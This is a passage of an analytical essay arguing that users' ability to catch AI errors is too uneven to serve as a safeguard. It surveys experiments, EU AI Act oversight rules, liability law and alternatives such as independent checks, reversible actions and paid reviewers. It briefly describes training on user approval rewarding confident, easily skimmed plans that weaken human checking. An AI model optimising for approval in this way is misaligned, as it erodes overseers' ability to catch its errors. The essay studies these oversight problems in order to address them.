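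Finally, users need to know how much to trust a checker that finds no errors. When the highlighting tool in Ki and colleagues' experiment found nothing, participants saw a message that the AI had not detected any errors. A person who can't read Spanish can't tell whether that means the translation is good or the checker is weak. A published record of how many planted errors the checker catches in that language, and how often it flags correct text, would help them judge.

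Some checkers are useful mainly to experts. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested automatic checks on English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. One check flagged the 20% of passages whose back-translations differed most from the original. In a sample deliberately weighted towards risky passages, the flagged passages included 67% of the major errors, though only 23% of them contained one. This check saves a Pali scholar a lot of reading, but someone who doesn't know Pali still can't tell which of the flagged translations are wrong or how to correct them.

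## Whether user oversight can serve as a safeguard

A safeguard keeps a risk acceptably low for the people who depend on it. The argument that user oversight cannot do this job has four premises:

1. A safeguard should protect everyone who depends on it to an acceptable level.
2. User oversight protects only people who can notice and correct errors in time.
3. That ability differs between groups.
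4. Training and better design will not soon close the difference.

User oversight should not be the main safeguard where errors do great harm or are irreversible. Users could still check output as an extra precaution.

Unequal ability to catch AI mistakes matters most when oversight works for the average user but not for some others. The inequality would do little harm if even the weakest checkers caught enough errors. If even the best caught too few, oversight would fail for everyone, and the third premise would be unnecessary. Oversight seems to fail this broadly on some tasks, since fewer than 14% of the professional testers in Anthropic's coding study refused a dangerous command.

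Suppose an agent makes a serious error in one task in 1,000, and one in 5,000 would be acceptable. Nine users in ten fix 90% of these errors, and the tenth fixes 40%. Users then fix 85% on average, which leaves one serious error in about 6,700 tasks. The product looks safe on average, but the users who fix only 40% are left with one serious error in about 1,700 tasks, three times the acceptable rate. The word "everyone" in the first premise rules out this kind of averaging.

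### Adults who accept the risk

Someone who uses a chatbot knowing it can be wrong seems to have made a choice similar to climbing a mountain or wiring their own lamp. Few people think a company should stop adults from doing those things because they might make a mistake.

This objection is especially strong for disabled people, who often have fewer alternatives. If a company stopped its app from reading medicine labels because some users can't check the result, sighted people would lose almost nothing, but a blind person who lives alone might have to wait for a visitor or guess. If the app misreads one label in 100 but the person would pick up the wrong bottle three times in 100 without it, removing the feature makes that person less safe.

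However, people need some idea of how large a risk is before they can accept it. People who accept a silent error usually think the output is right, as the blind participants in Hong and Kacorri's grocery experiment did. Users warned only that AI can make mistakes still don't know how often it makes them for people like themselves, or how many they would miss.

Users also can't accept a risk on someone else's behalf. A person who sends a neighbour a faulty translation of health guidance may have chosen to trust the tool, but the neighbour has not. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises research on human oversight for focusing on the professional who operates a system and neglecting the people its decisions affect.

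The first premise also doesn't imply that companies should take tools away. An ordinary smoke alarm may not wake a deaf sleeper, and the usual remedy is to add a flashing light or a vibrating pad. Similarly, a company can keep its label reader and add a source of information that doesn't depend on the photograph, such as a radio tag on the bottle. Recital 80 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, calls for "full and equal access for everyone" to AI technologies, including people with disabilities.

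Extra protection costs money, though, and a company that won't pay for it may withdraw the tool. This objection seems right when the risk falls only on a well-informed adult who would otherwise have no help, and that person should be able to use the tool. It is a much weaker reason for developers to leave in errors they could remove.

### Reports from a few alert users

User oversight might also protect people who never notice a mistake. If one accountant reports that an AI tax agent deducts pension contributions twice, the developer can fix the error for every customer. Suppose 5% of the people affected by a mistake notice it, and 1% of those who notice report it. If the mistake affects 10,000 people, the chance of at least one report is about 99%.

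This is a good reason to make reporting easy, and user-led audits have found faults that experts missed. But reporting works much better for large groups than for small ones. If only 200 people encounter a mistake, perhaps because it occurs in a language with few speakers, the chance that anyone reports it falls to about 10%.

Reports also come too late for people already harmed. Some mistakes happen only once, such as an agent's wrong guess about which folder on a particular computer is empty, so fixing them protects nobody else. And a fix may not last, as happened with Copilot's false claims about a German journalist.

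Developers also learn from users who report nothing. Mitchell and colleagues describe a hypothetical feedback loop in which developers treat users' approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate a system. If tired users approve plans after a glance, training may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next user's check even less thorough. Inattentive users could then make a product worse for attentive ones.

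Alert users may also be checking the wrong thing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a paper on the progress and limits of agents, points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a command. A plan to tidy a desktop looks the same whether the agent will delete the right folder or the wrong one.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) draws on policing to argue more broadly that, when AI automates analysis, a reviewer looking for errors must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently. Careful oversight therefore takes the time that the AI was supposed to save.

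This claim is too strong as a general rule, because some errors can be caught with a quick test. For example, one subtraction exposes the mistake on the invented tax form. But people need to know the subject to think of such a test, so quick tests may help experts more than beginners. The claim is more convincing for work such as a long written assessment of a case, where no quick test exists.

### How much the evidence on groups has to prove

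The evidence that some groups of users are better than others at noticing AI mistakes is mixed. In several experiments, experience with the task and knowledge of the source language affected how well people noticed errors. But blind and sighted people found similar shares of dictation errors by ear, and speakers of a minority language or dialect can spot mistakes that outsiders can't. Researchers have not shown that disabled people or second-language readers are worse at detecting AI errors in general.

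The argument doesn't need that claim. It is enough that, in many tasks, some of the people who rely on an AI's output lack the knowledge or evidence to notice a serious error in it. For example, someone who can't read Spanish can't judge a Spanish translation unaided. This version of the third premise is much better supported, and it avoids treating a blind accountant as a weak checker of tax returns.

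A company can't tell from the narrower premise how many of its customers fall below an acceptable level of protection. It would have to test the people who use the product. Without such tests, there is reason to be cautious about both sides' claims, but a company that presents user checking as a safeguard should be the one to show that it works. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental effort and recovery, because an approval button is very little evidence that oversight works.

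Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that writers use the phrase "human in the loop" to make AI decision systems seem safe without examining what the human can do. They compare this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their environmental record.

### Better systems and fewer checks

AI may be improving too quickly for the fourth premise to hold. Current models would avoid many of the errors seen in the older experiments, and automated checkers already block some dangerous actions without asking the user. If serious mistakes become very rare, it will matter less that some people can't catch them.

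One reply is that people will also check less. The model of delegating and checking predicts this, and some organisations plan for it. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) quotes an energy industry practitioner who wants humans in the loop at the start but expects to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grows.

This reply is probably true, but it doesn't show that users will be worse off. Take the invented groups A and B from the comparison of error rates, who meet five and ten errors per 100 tasks, and suppose that errors become ten times rarer and everyone stops checking:

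| | Errors left per 100 tasks, group A | Errors left per 100 tasks, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Current errors and checking | 2.3 | 8.5 |
| One-tenth of the errors, no checking | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Both groups are much better off. But people may respond to a better AI by giving it more or riskier work. If group A's members gave it five times as many tasks, they would have slightly more uncorrected errors than before. If the new tasks involved medicines or large payments, each error could also do more harm.

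Rapid progress therefore weakens the claim that unequal checking will leave many people in danger, but it doesn't make user oversight a better safeguard. In the second row of the table, users' safety depends entirely on the developer having made the system reliable.

### Whether oversight skills decline

Mitchell and colleagues think people's ability to oversee AI may get worse. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operators practice and the less they know about what is happening, so they are least prepared when their help is most needed.

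According to Mitchell and colleagues, "oversight degrades the overseer": people who use agents have fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider other explanations, and they lose track of the state of the work. Beginners may never develop the skills they would need to take over.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts and asks for authorisation, so the user has to follow a plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.

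Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust. Even a good interface can't fully deal with the fatigue of a long session.

Another objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably behave as intended. One reply is that nobody has demonstrated such reliability. Training on users' preferences may not produce it, because users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when those answers make them less sceptical.

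Users' ability to catch AI mistakes may plausibly decline over time, but the paper's summary overstates its evidence. Much of that evidence comes from earlier kinds of automation, from users' own reports and from other tasks, such as writing essays with AI. Evidence that people get worse at writing doesn't show that they will catch fewer of an agent's mistakes a year later. People can also learn from overseeing AI. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers fixed more silent defects after they learned which of their solutions had failed. Decline seems most likely among people who approve work for months without ever finding out what they missed.

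Many of the proposed remedies suit workplaces. An employer can plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, schedule breaks, rotate staff and have them practise without AI. It can also assign the review to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work. A parent using AI to translate a letter from school has nobody to arrange any of this. If employers adopt these measures and nothing changes for consumers, professional overseers will get better at catching errors and ordinary users will fall further behind.

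### What EU law requires

The AI Act distinguishes people who oversee AI at work from people who use it privately. Its main oversight duties cover only high-risk systems, which include AI for certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The current text of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies that put high-risk AI systems on the market to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The design must enable overseers to stop the system and to stay aware of automation bias.

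Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers have to catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias will be hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Knowing about the bias won't help a reviewer much if they have ten seconds per case.

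The Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Uses in law enforcement, border control, migration and asylum can be exempt where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, the organisations and professionals that use AI systems, must assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think that using such a system as instructed may pose a serious enough risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

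None of these duties on oversight applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but weakened the rule on AI literacy:

| Duty | Date |
|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | In application since 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
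| Oversight of listed high-risk uses (Articles 14 and 26) | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products (Articles 14 and 26) | Applies from 2 August 2028 |

Even then, the oversight rules will generally not cover high-risk systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

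The European Union's original literacy rule required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, without having to guarantee any particular level for any individual. The European Union says a strict duty would not suit every organisation and would burden small companies in particular. AI training has had mixed results, so even a guaranteed level of literacy would not have ensured that staff caught errors. But the weaker duty gives employers less reason to find out whether their training works.

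These rules do little for private users. Under the amended text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a person who uses AI for a purely personal activity is not a deployer and has no deployer duties. This protects people from unreasonable obligations, such as a legal duty to supervise a recipe app, but it also means nobody has to make sure that private users are competent to check the AI they use. The literacy rule covers staff and others who operate AI on an organisation's behalf, but not the organisation's customers.

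The oversight rules don't always cover professional use either. Preparing a client's tax return is not one of the listed high-risk uses, so Article 26 would not require an accountancy firm to assign a competent overseer to the agent in the tax example, though the firm's professional rules might.

Accessibility law can help disabled users with one part of checking, which is perceiving a system's warnings and outputs. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act*, a law firm's analysis, says that providers of high-risk systems must meet existing EU accessibility requirements where these apply. It adds that a system may pose a foreseeable risk of harm if disabled people can't perceive its warnings or outputs. A blind user needs warnings that work with a screen reader, but these don't give that user an independent way to check a photograph.

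### Sharing out the responsibility

The European Commission's *Article 9* page lists the AI Act's measures for managing risk from high-risk systems in order: removing or reducing risks through design, then controls for the risks that remain, and last, information and, where appropriate, training for deployers. Any risk left after these steps must be acceptable. Companies could follow the same order for consumer products.

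The invented tax return, with its pension contribution deducted twice, shows how the alternatives to user oversight differ:

| Measure | In the tax example | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer responsibility | The developer changes the agent so that it recognises contributions already deducted | Nothing, if the change works |
| Independent check | A separate program compares gross pay, taxable pay and the deduction | Nothing, if the check also repairs the error |
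| Reversible action | The agent holds the return for a week before filing it | Notice the error within the week |
| Limit by stakes | The agent can fill in the form but cannot submit it | Judge whether the form is right |
| Paid human support | A tax adviser reviews returns with unusual deductions | Answer the adviser's questions |

#### Developer responsibility

Developers see far more cases than any user and can fix an error for everyone at once. Liability law can give them a financial reason to do so. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Its stricter standards take effect by 9 December 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024).

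Product Law Perspective (2026), a legal website, points out that companies can't exclude or limit their liability to injured people by contract. So a clause telling users to verify everything wouldn't release a company from liability under the directive for an injury caused by its defective product. The European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive* reports that during negotiations in 2023, the governments of the member states also wanted the law to make clear that a warning alone can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

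Liability under the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses such as the penalty in the tax example. A person also has to discover that an AI error caused the harm before they can make a claim, so people who are bad at noticing errors are less likely to receive compensation. They still benefit if the threat of claims leads a company to make fewer errors.

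Very strict liability could also backfire. A company might make its product refuse any question about medicines, which would most hurt the people with the fewest alternatives. Developers can't take responsibility for everything, either. If a user asks for the cheapest flight and forgets to mention a wheelchair, the agent can ask about special needs, but only the user knows the answer.

Some responsibility should remain with users, especially for instructions they give knowingly. But *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper on crimes involving AI agents, finds that negligence law would fill only part of the gap in responsibility, because people can't always foresee what a complex agent will do. It also describes human review as impractical when several agents make many decisions in quick succession.

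*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test called tracing, under which someone is responsible for a system's behaviour if they understood it and could influence it. A user who approves a command they can't read fails the test because they don't understand it, as does a user who learns of a purchase too late to influence it. The paper gives the example of an Indian ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. When the system denied someone food, no identifiable person was effectively responsible.

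#### Independent checks

A separate checker can protect people who would never have suspected a mistake, provided it doesn't make the same errors as the system it checks. Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing human reviewers who don't benefit from approving the output, so that a salesperson doesn't review the AI's description of their own product. They also suggest comparing an agent's summaries with the raw record of its actions. A company could do this for all its customers, including those who can't read the record.

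Independent checks cost money, slow the work down, and can raise false alarms. They make the most sense where one check protects many people, as with a tax rule that applies to every return, or where a single error could do great harm.

#### Reversible actions

Delaying an action or making it reversible gives users longer to correct a mistake and gives other people a chance to notice it. For example, a week's delay before filing a tax return lets a newcomer show it to a friend, and a company can keep deleted files so that they can be restored. These measures do little for errors that nobody notices in time, and some actions can't be undone, such as sharing a private message with a stranger. Delay can also cause harm, for instance when someone needs to make an urgent payment.

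#### Limits by stakes

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching the type of oversight to what is at stake. People review the system's overall results before and during its use, monitor it and step in when something looks wrong, and approve individual actions only when those actions exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people. With fewer actions to approve, people should be able to give each one more attention.

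A fixed spending limit above which an agent needs approval doesn't suit everyone. An unwanted purchase of 50 euros is a nuisance to one person but uses up another's food budget for the week, so users should be able to lower the limit. Unless the limit applies to total spending, an agent could also stay under it by making several small purchases. The approver still has to understand the request, so for some users someone else would have to approve it.

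Requiring extra approval for "vulnerable" people raises the autonomy objection again. An app that required a second person to approve every purchase by a blind customer would take away independence that sighted customers keep, and would do so because of group membership, which is a poor guide to ability. The app could avoid this by basing the limit on the action rather than the user and making extra approval optional.

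#### Paid human support

A company could employ people to answer users' questions about doubtful results, or to review certain tasks without being asked. Unlike a volunteer or a relative, these employees could be trained, available at fixed times and bound by confidentiality. They could also work in the user's language.

The cost of support from reviewers depends on how many tasks they review. For example, if six minutes of a reviewer's time costs $3, reviewing every task adds $3 to each, while reviewing one in 200 adds an average of 1.5 cents per task. That makes support affordable for rare, serious cases but not for everything people ask an AI to do.

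If reviewers see a case only when a user asks, people who suspect nothing get no help, so the product has to send some cases automatically. Reviewers can also get tired and start approving by habit, but because overseeing is their job, the breaks, rotation and planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues recommend are practical for them. Users should still have a say in what a reviewer sees. A blind customer might want a pharmacist to confirm every medicine label but prefer that nobody else read their letters.
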